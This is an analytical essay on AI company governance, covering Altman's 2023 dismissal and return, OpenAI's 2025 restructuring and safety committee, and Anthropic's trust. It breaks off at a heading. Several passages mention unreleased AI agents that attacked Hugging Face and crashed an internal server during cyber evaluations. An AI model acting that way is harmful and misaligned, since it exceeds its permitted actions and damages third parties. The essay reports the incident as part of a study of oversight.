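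Investors pressed for Altman's return. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed to hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to join a new Microsoft subsidiary under Altman and Brockman. Meanwhile, Murati was trying to bring Altman back to OpenAI, and used her position as interim chief executive to rehire him. She and Altman exchanged 78 text messages in 14 hours. Early on Monday 20 November she told him that things looked "directionally very bad", because the directors had chosen Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming company Twitch, to replace them both. Altman wrote that he was "still willing to just walk away if that helps".

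Employees then threatened in a letter to resign and join the Microsoft subsidiary unless the directors stepped down and reinstated Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), and Field puts the final number above 750. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, three days after helping to dismiss Altman. According to Fortune (2026), he testified in 2026 that he had signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

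The directors gave in on 21 November and reinstated Altman as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined as a director. Altman did not regain his board seat until March 2024, after WilmerHale had finished its review.

### What Altman told the directors about safety

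Some of the alleged falsehoods concerned the Deployment Safety Board, a committee OpenAI ran with Microsoft to review models before release. In Hagey's account, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later found out that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval.

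Murati testified that Altman later told her OpenAI's lawyers had said another model could skip the committee's review. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Sutskever's memo had a section on what appears to be the same incident, involving GPT-4 Turbo. His account doesn't independently support hers, because he got the story from Murati and never spoke to Jason Kwon, the executive whose legal opinion was in question. He also did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

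Other complaints had less to do with safety. The directors were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, though he said he did not benefit from it. In a 2024 interview, Toner said that the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter, and she accused Altman of "in some cases outright lying to the board". *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* examines the interview claim by claim.

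The evidence for these claims varies in strength:

| Claim | Who made it | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The committee had approved one GPT-4 enhancement, not three | Hagey, from insiders' accounts | Book reporting |
| Nobody told the directors about the test in India | Hagey; the test also came up at the trial | Book reporting, with some support from the trial |
| Altman wrongly told Murati that lawyers had cleared a model to skip review | Murati | Sworn and first-hand |
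| Altman lied about the same review | Sutskever | Sworn but second-hand, from Murati |
| Altman misled a director about McCauley's wishes | McCauley | Sworn |
| The directors learned about ChatGPT from Twitter | Toner | First-hand public statement |

Altman testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). He called himself honest and trustworthy and criticised how the board had removed him. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, defended Altman in reply to the deposition, writing that history would show him to be "no more flawed than anyone".

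Misunderstanding is a more plausible explanation for some of the claims than for others. A chief executive might lose track of which features a committee had approved, or not hear about a test run by Microsoft in time to report it. Murati described Altman as "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026), which is harder to attribute to poor memory if it happened often. But a busy executive can also change his mind between two meetings. This could explain Sutskever's best example of a lie, in which Altman told him and Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run.

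None of the claims describes a disaster. The committee's reviews were also rather informal at the time. According to Lopatto, Toner said in her deposition that its methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, and compared building AI models to alchemy. A launch that skipped such a review may have been no more dangerous than one that passed it. Schizer argued that directors can't accept false statements about a safety review even if the model later proves safe. He assumed that Musk's lawyers had their facts right, but the principle is reasonable because directors have to decide before they know how a launch will turn out.

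### Lower tolerance for risk or less trust

Directors with a lower risk threshold than their chief executive would want to stop a launch that he would approve, even if they all believed the same report. To outsiders, the 2023 dismissal looked like such a disagreement, because Toner and McCauley had ties to groups worried about catastrophic risks and Sutskever led research on controlling very capable AI.

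Loss of trust can produce the same conflict without any difference in thresholds. Suppose that 10 percent of launches would be seriously dangerous, and that testers detect the danger in nine out of ten such cases. The directors hear about a problem only if the chief executive passes it on. If d is the chance that the testers detect a danger and h is the chance that he reports it, the chance that a dangerous launch reaches the board with no warning is:

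m = 1 − d × h

The formula for the risk that remains after a passed test, p = πm / (πm + 1 − π), then gives the risk of a launch about which the directors have heard nothing bad. Here π is 10 percent and d is 0.9:

| Chance that the chief executive reports a danger (h) | Chance of no warning about a dangerous launch (m) | Remaining risk (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10 | 1.1% |
| 90% | 0.19 | 2.1% |
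| 50% | 0.55 | 5.8% |

A director with a risk threshold of 2 percent would approve the launch if the chief executive always reported bad news, but would refuse if he reported it only half the time. To approve, the director would need to believe that he passed on at least 91 percent of the dangers. A few false statements about approvals could easily lower that belief enough to change the decision, even if the director's threshold and the test evidence stayed the same.

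The two explanations can also work together, because directors who accept less risk need more reliable information. A director with a threshold of 10 percent would approve the launch in all three cases and could tolerate an unreliable chief executive.

WilmerHale conducted dozens of interviews and read more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the board removed Altman because trust between them had broken down. The decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", or out of concerns about the pace of development. The firm judged the board's public statement accurate, but also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This means that the directors were allowed to dismiss him but were not obliged to. Fortune (2024) overstated the finding by taking it to mean that the board should not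 have fired him.

The review warrants caution because OpenAI published only a summary, and the committee that hired the firm consisted of directors who had joined as part of the deal to bring Altman back. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt those directors' independence but could not judge the investigation itself. The phrase "product safety" is also ambiguous. If Altman gave false information about safety reviews, the directors' complaint was about both honesty and safety, but it would fall under trust in the summary.

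The participants' accounts mostly agree with the review. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" and that the pattern concerned Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". McCauley said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." Murati's complaints were about management. Mowshowitz, who worries a great deal about AI risk and is critical of Altman, also concludes that the dispute was mostly about ordinary business problems.

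The directors' actions also fit this explanation. Nobody has testified that they ordered a pause in training, internal use or release, or that Altman refused their request for one. Their first choice to succeed him was Murati, who had helped build OpenAI's products as chief technology officer. If their main aim had been to slow the company down, they would probably have looked for someone else.

Some evidence suggests that concern about AI safety also played a part. Sutskever testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to safe AGI", according to Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can. Murati texted Altman that the directors didn't want his "hand on agi". McCauley said she was worried about weak oversight because the stakes for safety "were going to get a lot higher". These remarks show that the directors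 cared about catastrophic risk and that this made honesty matter more to them, but they don't show a disagreement about any particular launch.

Toner's remark about destroying the company is the strongest evidence of a real difference in values. It concerns C, the cost of the precaution in the cost–loss rule. For a director of a nonprofit, the loss of OpenAI matters only as far as it harms the mission, so C could be small even if a company worth billions were destroyed. The executives saw OpenAI's survival as essential to the mission. But Toner made the remark after the dismissal, when the executives were threatening to leave, and the account of it comes from Sutskever, who disagreed with it. It may better explain why some directors held out over the weekend than why they dismissed Altman.

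### Why legal power was not enough

WilmerHale found that the directors expected Altman's dismissal to ease OpenAI's internal management problems and did not anticipate that it would destabilise the company. Sutskever had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". The directors gave important partners no advance notice. They also made no full inquiry, so they had no finished case to present when people asked for reasons.

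While the board stayed silent, other people gave their own accounts. McCauley testified that she heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Nadella called Brockman to ask whether something terrible had happened, and Brockman said no. If the board had investigated for a month, given Altman a chance to reply and written down its findings, it would have had an answer ready for both the staff and Microsoft. But that month would also have given Altman time to learn of the discussions and, as Sutskever feared, end them.

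The material the directors did have was hard to publish because much of it came from private messages that Murati had supplied. Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much she had influenced the decision. Without her consent, the directors could explain their decision only by exposing a source who was also their new chief executive.

Mowshowitz believes the dismissal would have succeeded if the directors, Murati and Sutskever had given their reasons from the start. It might have, but Murati still wanted Altman back even though she knew the reasons better than almost anyone and told him that the directors had gone through them with her again that weekend. A full explanation would have addressed the suspicions of employees who thought there was a plot, but it would have had less effect on those who thought OpenAI could not survive without Altman, whatever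 he had done.

The board also lacked a successor whom employees would follow. According to Toner, Murati said she would stay on as interim chief executive only if the board could "legitimize" its decision, but the directors were counting on her support to do that. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow," Toner said, "and she didn't realize that she was the wind." Murati defended her conduct at a conference in June 2026, saying that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly to provide continuity. Shear, the second interim chief executive, came from outside the company and had no allies in it.

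The employees' ability to leave together finally defeated the directors. The nonprofit controlled a company but could not make anybody work there. A researcher who resigns alone loses colleagues, computing power and perhaps unvested shares. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power, and its offer would have let hundreds of people move at once and keep working for the same leaders, with computing power from the same supplier.

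This changed the directors' calculation even if their opinion of Altman stayed the same. Suppose they had put the harm from a catastrophe at 1,000 units and thought that a chief executive they could not trust made it 3 percentage points more likely. Replacing him would reduce the expected harm by 30 units, which would clearly justify doing so if the disruption to OpenAI caused 10 units of harm. After the letter, the disruption might cause 100 units, because OpenAI would lose nearly everyone. Replacing him would also prevent much less harm, since he would lead the same researchers at Microsoft, where the nonprofit's directors had no authority over him. If his removal eliminated only a tenth of the added risk, the benefit would fall from 30 units to 3.

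| | Cost of replacing Altman | Expected harm prevented | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the letter | 10 | 30 | Replace him |
| After the letter | 100 | 3 | Take him back |

The employees' threat to leave made the directors' decision more damaging and less effective. The directors could have stood by it on the assumption that the employees were bluffing. Signing the letter did not commit anyone to resigning, and some of those who signed would surely have stayed. But if the directors were wrong, there would have been no company left for them to oversee.

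### Why nearly all the employees signed

Money is an obvious explanation for employees' support of Altman. They had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. An employee who expected to sell $1 million of shares, and thought there was a 50% chance that the company would collapse without Altman, faced an expected loss of $500,000. Investors had no vote under the nonprofit's structure, but OpenAI also paid its staff in equity, so employees had much the same financial interest as investors.

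Some employees may also have signed out of loyalty to Altman, or simply because they thought he was good at his job. He had led the company through the success of ChatGPT and hired many of the people who signed. Employees posted hearts on social media in support of his return.

The letter expressed distrust of the board. Its signatories complained that "the process through which you terminated Sam Altman" had put their work at risk and undermined the mission. They also objected that the directors had replaced Murati within two days. Someone could have signed for these reasons without liking Altman much or owning any shares. But signatories may also have had motives that few people would state in an open letter, such as wanting to sell their stock.

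Employees also influenced one another. Once several hundred had signed the letter threatening to leave, those who hadn't were conspicuous and risked being left at a company without their colleagues. Even an employee who agreed with the board would have had little reason to stay behind. The last hundred signatures are therefore weaker evidence of what employees wanted than the first hundred.

Sutskever and Murati both signed the letter despite having complained about Altman at length, so loyalty to him was not necessary for signing. Both later said they signed because OpenAI would otherwise have been destroyed. Sutskever may also have had a financial motive, because he owned a large stake in the company, which he estimated at about $7 billion in 2026, according to ABC7 News. He testified that on the day after the dismissal he was not concerned about losing his equity. When he testified, he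 still had an interest in OpenAI's success and believed that the company was probably paying his legal fees. These ties make his criticism of Altman more credible, since it could only hurt the company, but they don't do much to support his account of his own motives.

It is hard to infer employees' motives from the number of signatures. If 700 of 770 employees signed, and all 70 who didn't were in the half of the staff with the fewest shares, then 315 of the 385 people in that half still signed, or 82 percent. With 750 signatures, the figure would be at least 95 percent. Most employees with relatively little money at stake therefore signed too, so the share sale can't be the whole explanation unless even small holdings mattered a great deal. Loyalty, distrust and pressure from colleagues could each account for the rest.

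OpenAI's records probably contain better evidence, and the time of each signature would help most, especially for the hours before signing became the norm. If money was the main motive, employees with a lot of stock to sell should have signed earlier than colleagues of the same seniority who had none. If it was loyalty, the early signers should mostly be people Altman had hired or worked with closely, regardless of how much stock they owned. If it was distrust of the board, signatures should have jumped after the directors replaced Murati with Shear. Researchers could also ask former employees, anonymously, whether they would have signed if the board had published its reasons, or if the share sale had been guaranteed to go ahead. Answers given years later would be less reliable than timestamps, because people now know the outcome.

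### The new board

The nonprofit kept its legal power after Altman's return, and OpenAI did not change its corporate structure until 2025. But the board's membership had changed. In March 2024 three more directors joined: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who had run the Gates Foundation, Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony, and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, testified that she was concerned that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those who had left. However, all three sat on the boards of large companies, and Sutskever had blamed the old board's haste on its inexperience in board matters.

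The new board unanimously endorsed Altman and Brockman. It also adopted new governance guidelines, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. The hotline addresses a weakness of the old board, which had depended on what Altman told it and on screenshots from two of his colleagues. An employee who knows that a model has skipped a safety review can report it without the chief executive's knowledge. The directors would still need enough of the staff to stay if they acted on such a report against his wishes.

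## Nonprofit control and public benefit status: OpenAI since 2025

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, still chooses the company's directors, and one of its committees can halt the release of a model. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, insisted on both powers before they agreed not to oppose the change. The committee can decide whether to halt a release, and the law on public benefit corporations would oblige it to do so only in extreme cases.

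### What the law requires of directors

The directors of a conventional Delaware company ultimately serve its shareholders. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. The statute doesn't set the relative weight of each.

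A board can therefore pause for the public's benefit even if the share price falls, but it can usually choose to continue instead. Directors have done their duty if their decision was informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". In the first worked example, Executives A and B agreed on the probability of harm, but only A wanted to pause. If they were directors who had studied the test results, a court would probably protect either decision. It might not protect a board that had never asked for the results, so the law gives directors a stronger reason to review the results than to pause because of them.

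Nobody had tested these rules in court until July 2026. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco) describes a case in which investors lent money to a company on terms that could raise their stake from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent. Other shareholders complained that the directors hadn't checked for a better deal elsewhere. The judge dismissed the claims and held that directors selling control of a public benefit corporation can't aim only for the best price. He also read the "sound judgment" condition as excluding only decisions that waste the company's assets, so directors can easily meet it. The shareholders' complaint was about money, so the case doesn't settle what would happen if directors neglected the public benefit.

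Very few people could sue to enforce the balancing duty at OpenAI. Only shareholders can, and in an unlisted company they must together own at least 2 percent of the shares. At the $852 billion valuation that OpenAI reached in March 2026, that is about $17 billion of stock. The Foundation and Microsoft each own enough. A member of the public injured by a model could sue for the injury under other laws, but could not sue the directors for striking the wrong balance.

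### The terms of the restructuring

OpenAI had first proposed something quite different. Under its plan of December 2024, the company would have run itself while the nonprofit paid for charitable work in health, education and science. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI dropped this plan after Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, and California's, Rob Bonta, intervened. The final terms appear in her announcement and in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed:

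- Only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' money "or any other interest".
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has a right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. It can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.
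- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's control or mission, or to any weakening of its right to appoint directors.

When the restructuring closed, the Foundation owned 26 percent of the company, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors the rest, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation's right to appoint directors comes from a special class of shares that only it holds, so it would keep that right even if its stake shrank. Fortune (2026) wrote that the nonprofit had "ceded 74% control", but that figure describes ownership.

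Shareholders have a limited power to remove directors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a group of lawyers and a former OpenAI employee who campaigned against the original plan, cites the rules in the company's certificate of incorporation. A two-thirds vote can remove a director, but shareholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation voted its 26 percent against a removal, owners of about 90 percent of the other shares would have to support it. Even then, they could remove only three of the nine directors in a year, and the Foundation would choose the replacements.

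The terms also preserve the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. In theory, this promise could end a race between two careful companies, but OpenAI would decide whether a rival was careful enough to qualify. Not For Private Gain also points out that the promise isn't in the certificate of incorporation, where it would be legally binding.

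### Deciding on the mission alone

The rule about considering only the mission could greatly lower a director's risk threshold. Executive A's pause caused a loss of 10 and halved the risk of a loss of 1,000, which gave a threshold of 2 percent. Suppose 8 of the 10 was profit lost to shareholders and 2 was harm to the public from waiting longer for medicines and services. A director who counts only the 2 has a threshold of 2/(0.5 × 1,000), or 0.4 percent.

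However, lost profit can harm the mission. A director might argue that OpenAI's revenue pays for its safety research, or that a poorer OpenAI would leave AGI to a less careful company. If half of the lost profit counts for reasons like these, the cost of the pause is 6 and the threshold is 1.2 percent. A director who cares only about the mission can also believe that rivals would make a pause useless. So the rule excludes a motive that outsiders can't observe and still allows most of the arguments that executives already use. Not For Private Gain recommends that the committee record its reasons when it makes each important decision, which would at least give the attorneys general a record to examine.

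The Foundation's wealth complicates the rule further. It has $167 billion, according to a New York Times figure relayed in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). If nearly all of this is OpenAI stock, a 10 percent fall in the company's value would cost the Foundation about $17 billion that it could have spent on curing diseases or making AI safer. The Foundation will also receive extra shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years. Not For Private Gain worries that this rewards speed over caution.

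A short pause would barely affect that reward. To rise tenfold in fifteen years, the share price has to grow by about 16.6 percent a year. If a pause stopped growth for six months, the price would have to grow by about 17.2 percent a year for the remaining time. The reward therefore gives the Foundation a much stronger reason to avoid permanently losing OpenAI's lead, which executives also say they fear, than to avoid a short pause.

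On matters other than safety and security, the directors go back to balancing the mission against the interests of stockholders and others. Neither attorney general's terms fully define "safety and security", though California's include every decision that members of the Safety and Security Committee make in that role. This covers a release that the committee reviews, but it might not cover a decision to lobby against an AI safety law, which could affect the risk more than any single release.

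### How the committee could stop a release

A decision to stop a release would normally start with OpenAI's own staff:

| Stage | Who acts | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Safety staff | Report evidence of danger |
| Internal review | Safety Advisory Group | Find that the model has crossed a capability threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for more investigation |
| Decision | OpenAI's leadership | Release the model, delay it or add safeguards |
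| Oversight | Safety and Security Committee | Approve the release, ask for more information, require safeguards or halt the release |
| Reversal | The committee, or perhaps the Foundation's full board | Allow the release after all |

The company has promised by contract to respect the committee's approval right. If its directors ignored a halt, they would break that contract and the Foundation could remove them. A reversal is more likely to come from the full Foundation board. The published terms don't prevent the board from replacing the committee's members, and it may reduce the committee's authority if it first tells California's attorney general. That would take six of the eleven directors, assuming an ordinary majority vote.

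OpenAI hasn't published the contract or the 2024 resolution that sets out the committee's powers, so outsiders don't know how its members vote or exactly what they can veto. The published terms mention halting releases but not halting training or internal use. But the committee oversees "model development" and can require "mitigation measures", which might include stopping a training run. This uncertainty matters because the models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased, so a committee that could only block releases couldn't have prevented the attack.

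### What the committee has done

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the committee, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested the delay of a model. He said that its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the testimony in a review of OpenAI's first year under the new terms. The testimony is some evidence that the nonprofit has imposed its values on the company. Robert Weissman, a critic of the restructuring, had told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever done so.

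It is hard to know how much these delays mattered, because Kolter didn't name the models or say how long the delays lasted. A lack of resistance might mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has never asked them to give up much. The restructuring may have had nothing to do with the delays, since the committee already existed in 2024 and California's terms describe its approval right as "consistent with current practice". No public evidence shows that the committee ordered any of OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026.

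The Hugging Face attack suggests that staff well below the committee's level can make important decisions. Employees linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI fixed the fault and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee the investigation. In September, TechCrunch reported that Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents, although his committee had the final say on releases.

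The committee also appears to have no staff of its own. Its members are part-time directors, and the Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mostly for its charitable work. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". The committee could probably get staff if it asked, however, because California's terms require the company to lend the Foundation any employees it reasonably needs, without charge, and the Foundation's board makes the final decision if the two disagree.

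Independent staff could significantly improve the information the committee receives. In the earlier example, a launch with no reported problems carried a remaining risk of 5.8 percent if the chief executive passed on only half of the dangers that testers found. If the committee's own staff discovered half of the dangers he left out, the committee would learn of 75 percent of those the testers found, and the remaining risk would drop to about 3.5 percent. A director with a threshold of 5 percent could then approve a launch that they would otherwise have had to stop, so independent staff can also help executives who want to release a safe model.

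### Who sits on the boards

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, as the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* points out. The Foundation can remove the company's directors, but these nine would have to use that power on themselves. OpenAI says it wants the overlap to avoid "fragmented governance". The overlap does let the Foundation's directors know what the company is doing, which the directors in 2023 often felt they did not. But as Foundation directors, the nine owe a duty only to the mission, while as company directors they must usually balance it against shareholders' financial interests. California requires them to take annual training on the difference.

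Altman and Adam D'Angelo are the only current directors who were on the board before the 2023 crisis. Nonprofit boards like OpenAI's generally choose their own new members, so the people who settled that crisis, and those they recruited, have shaped the current board.

Not For Private Gain counts six directors with business ties to OpenAI or its market. They are Altman; Taylor, whose company builds chatbots on OpenAI's models; D'Angelo, whose company Quora is a major customer; Adebayo Ogunlesi, whose investment firm is a partner in a fund for AI data centres; and the bank chief executives David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined in July 2026. All six sit on both the Foundation's board, which has eleven directors, and the company's board, which has nine.

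These ties differ in strength. A bank that buys OpenAI's software would gain little from a model's earlier release and could lose a lot if the model helped criminals attack it. A data-centre investor has more reason to want OpenAI to keep growing. The company's board decides which directors count as independent, so it has approved some of these ties without any outside check.

The two directors who sit only on the Foundation's board are Kolter and Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026. Both attend the company's board meetings without a vote. When OpenAI made the committee independent of its executives in 2024, its members were Kolter, D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. If D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman are all still members, three of the committee's five members also sit on the company's board.

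In a footnote to his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano estimated a 4 percent risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over the next year, and 15 percent over the next three. He described these numbers as a subjective belief rather than the result of a precise model. They imply that if the first year passes safely, the risk rises to about 6 percent in each of the following two. He doesn't think OpenAI or the rest of the industry is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

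He has only one vote, and because his estimate covers the whole industry, it doesn't show how he would vote on a particular release. He thinks an acceptable level of risk would require domestic and international coordination, but that companies can also do a lot alone, including "slowing development as necessary". He may be most useful for recognizing weak test results.

### Stronger or weaker than the 2023 board

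The new structure is stronger than the old one. The 2023 directors had a general duty to the mission, but no state official had agreed specific terms with OpenAI or met its leaders regularly to check compliance. OpenAI's senior executives must now be available to California's attorney general every quarter, and the state can take OpenAI to court in San Francisco if it breaks the agreement. California has also opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

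The committee can also delay a release, which is less drastic than dismissing the chief executive. Hundreds of employees threatened to leave when the old board dismissed Altman, but they are unlikely to resign over a three-week delay. The old board could have ordered a delay too, but a standing committee with a regular place in the release process can do so without starting a fight over who runs the company. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who helped to write both Not For Private Gain reviews, argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the attorneys general won significant safety powers, even though the public lost a great deal in the restructuring.

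The October 2025 restructuring narrowed the nonprofit's control. Before then, the nonprofit could direct the whole business, the mission took priority over profit in every decision, and the nonprofit was to govern AGI once OpenAI had built it. Now the mission takes priority only on safety and security, and the Foundation has no separate right to govern AGI. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports the view that little has changed in practice, because two nearly identical boards "largely defer to Altman".

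State oversight is also limited because neither attorney general can order a pause. To obtain one, they would have to learn of the danger, which took OpenAI itself a week in the Hugging Face case, and then persuade a judge that the directors had violated their duties. A court case could take months or years, so the threat of one might influence the next release but would rarely stop the current one.

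On balance, the committee is better placed than the 2023 board to delay a single release and resist pressure from investors. It is probably no better placed to overrule executives and employees who are determined to continue, because the agreements do not prevent staff from leaving together for a company without such a committee.

### Plans for a stock market listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 and announced the filing because it expected a leak, as O'Brien reported in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). The company said a listing "may be a while" because some things would be easier to do as a private company. In August, its finance chief told employees that it would be publicly traded in 2027 or sooner, and Altman has since ruled out 2026.

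A stock market listing would not by itself end the Foundation's right to appoint directors, and the company would need the Foundation's written consent to create most kinds of shares that carry a vote on directors. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the right to appoint directors and the committee's contract will continue after a listing.

If OpenAI listed its shares, shareholders would find it much easier to sue. In a listed public benefit corporation, they need only $2 million of stock between them to enforce the balancing duty, compared with about $17 billion at OpenAI's March valuation. They could sue over excessive risk-taking, but they seem more likely to sue over a pause that cost them money. They would probably lose, because a board that paused for safety reasons could point to the rule that it must ignore shareholders' financial interests in such decisions. Directors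 may still dislike being sued, and a fall in the share price on the day of a pause would make its cost visible, which a private valuation doesn't.

### Developers without a mission guardian

At Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, no separate body has the power to put a mission ahead of profit. DeepMind's founders tried to create one. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they had spent years negotiating for more independence from Google, which bought the company in 2014. They had considered a legal structure like those used by nonprofits, because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021, and DeepMind remains part of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

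Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, holds a majority of the shareholder votes, so he can replace the board. Elon Musk set up xAI in Nevada as a benefit corporation, the state's equivalent of a public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had given up that status by May 2024. Also in 2024, Musk sued OpenAI. His rocket company, SpaceX, has since acquired xAI.

All three companies could still pause. Directors of an ordinary company can defend a pause as protecting its long-term value from lawsuits, regulation or a damaged reputation. Alphabet and Meta also earn most of their money from advertising, so a delay to one model would threaten a smaller share of their income than at OpenAI. Meta's investors could not dismiss Zuckerberg for stopping training for a year.

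A director who counts only the company's losses will tolerate more risk to everyone else than one who also counts the public's. A safety researcher at Meta who thought a 5 percent risk was too high could try to persuade Zuckerberg, but nobody inside the company could overrule him.

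## Anthropic's trust, founder shares and the limits on both

At Anthropic, two groups share the kind of power that Zuckerberg holds alone at Meta. The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, who own no Anthropic stock, elect a majority of the company's directors. Seven founders control most other shareholder votes through a special share, which Anthropic created for its stock market listing in November 2026. The trustees could probably bring about a pause that the founders opposed, but the founders may be able to end the trust if enough employees agree.

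### Why Anthropic made the trust

The directors of a public benefit corporation may put the public ahead of profit, but shareholders normally elect them and can replace those who do so too often. Anthropic added the trust to deal with this problem, and wrote that it wanted directors to have suitable incentives at "key junctures", when its decisions would affect people far beyond the company.

The trust's outside lawyers explained its design in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic issued a special class of stock, Class T, that lets the trustees elect some of the directors. At first they could elect one of five, and that number was to rise to three as time passed or the company raised more money. By October 2026 the board had grown to seven directors, and the trust could choose four of them, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei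 Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article.

The trust has five seats, and Lichtenberg counted four trustees in late October. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, and Ben Bernanke led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis. The newest is Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who also advises the US government on national security. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put more pressure on the whole arrangement.

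Anthropic's executives picked the first trustees. Trustees now serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, although *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that unpublished rules may also apply. Membership has changed quickly. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, had joined, but he was not among the four trustees in October. Bernanke and Stubbs were in their first six months as trustees when the company listed its shares.

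Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise, but none of the four trustees built a career in it. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance in general rather than for AI safety. That may matter less than it seems, because the trustees choose directors and do not review individual models, and someone can be good at choosing people without being able to judge a test result. But trustees who can't judge the results will find it hard to tell whether their directors are being too easily reassured.

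### What the Class T share can do

The trust holds a single Class T share, which pays no dividends and never expires. The share lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the directors. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the prospectus rules out any trustee authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees can advise, but they can't order a pause in training, internal use or release.

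The article in Bilanz nevertheless describes the trust as able to block important decisions. Both descriptions can be right if the trust blocks them through the board. Under the charter in force before the listing, Anthropic had to warn the trustees before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. loops presumes that the warning is meant to let the trustees' directors stop the action.

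This only works if the trustees keep their seats on the board filled. Jay Kreps, one of the directors they had elected, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust (Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan) and three others (Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi). For at least four months, the trust was entitled to a majority but had chosen only half of the sitting directors. The charter allowed the chief executive, Dario Amodei, to break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so he could have decided the matter if the trust's three directors had voted for a pause and the others against it.

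KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Liddell, a former White House official, and Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, also make up the board's safety and risk committee. The trust appointed both, so the committee is more independent of the founders than the full board is. Neither has a background in AI safety.

### The shares created for the listing

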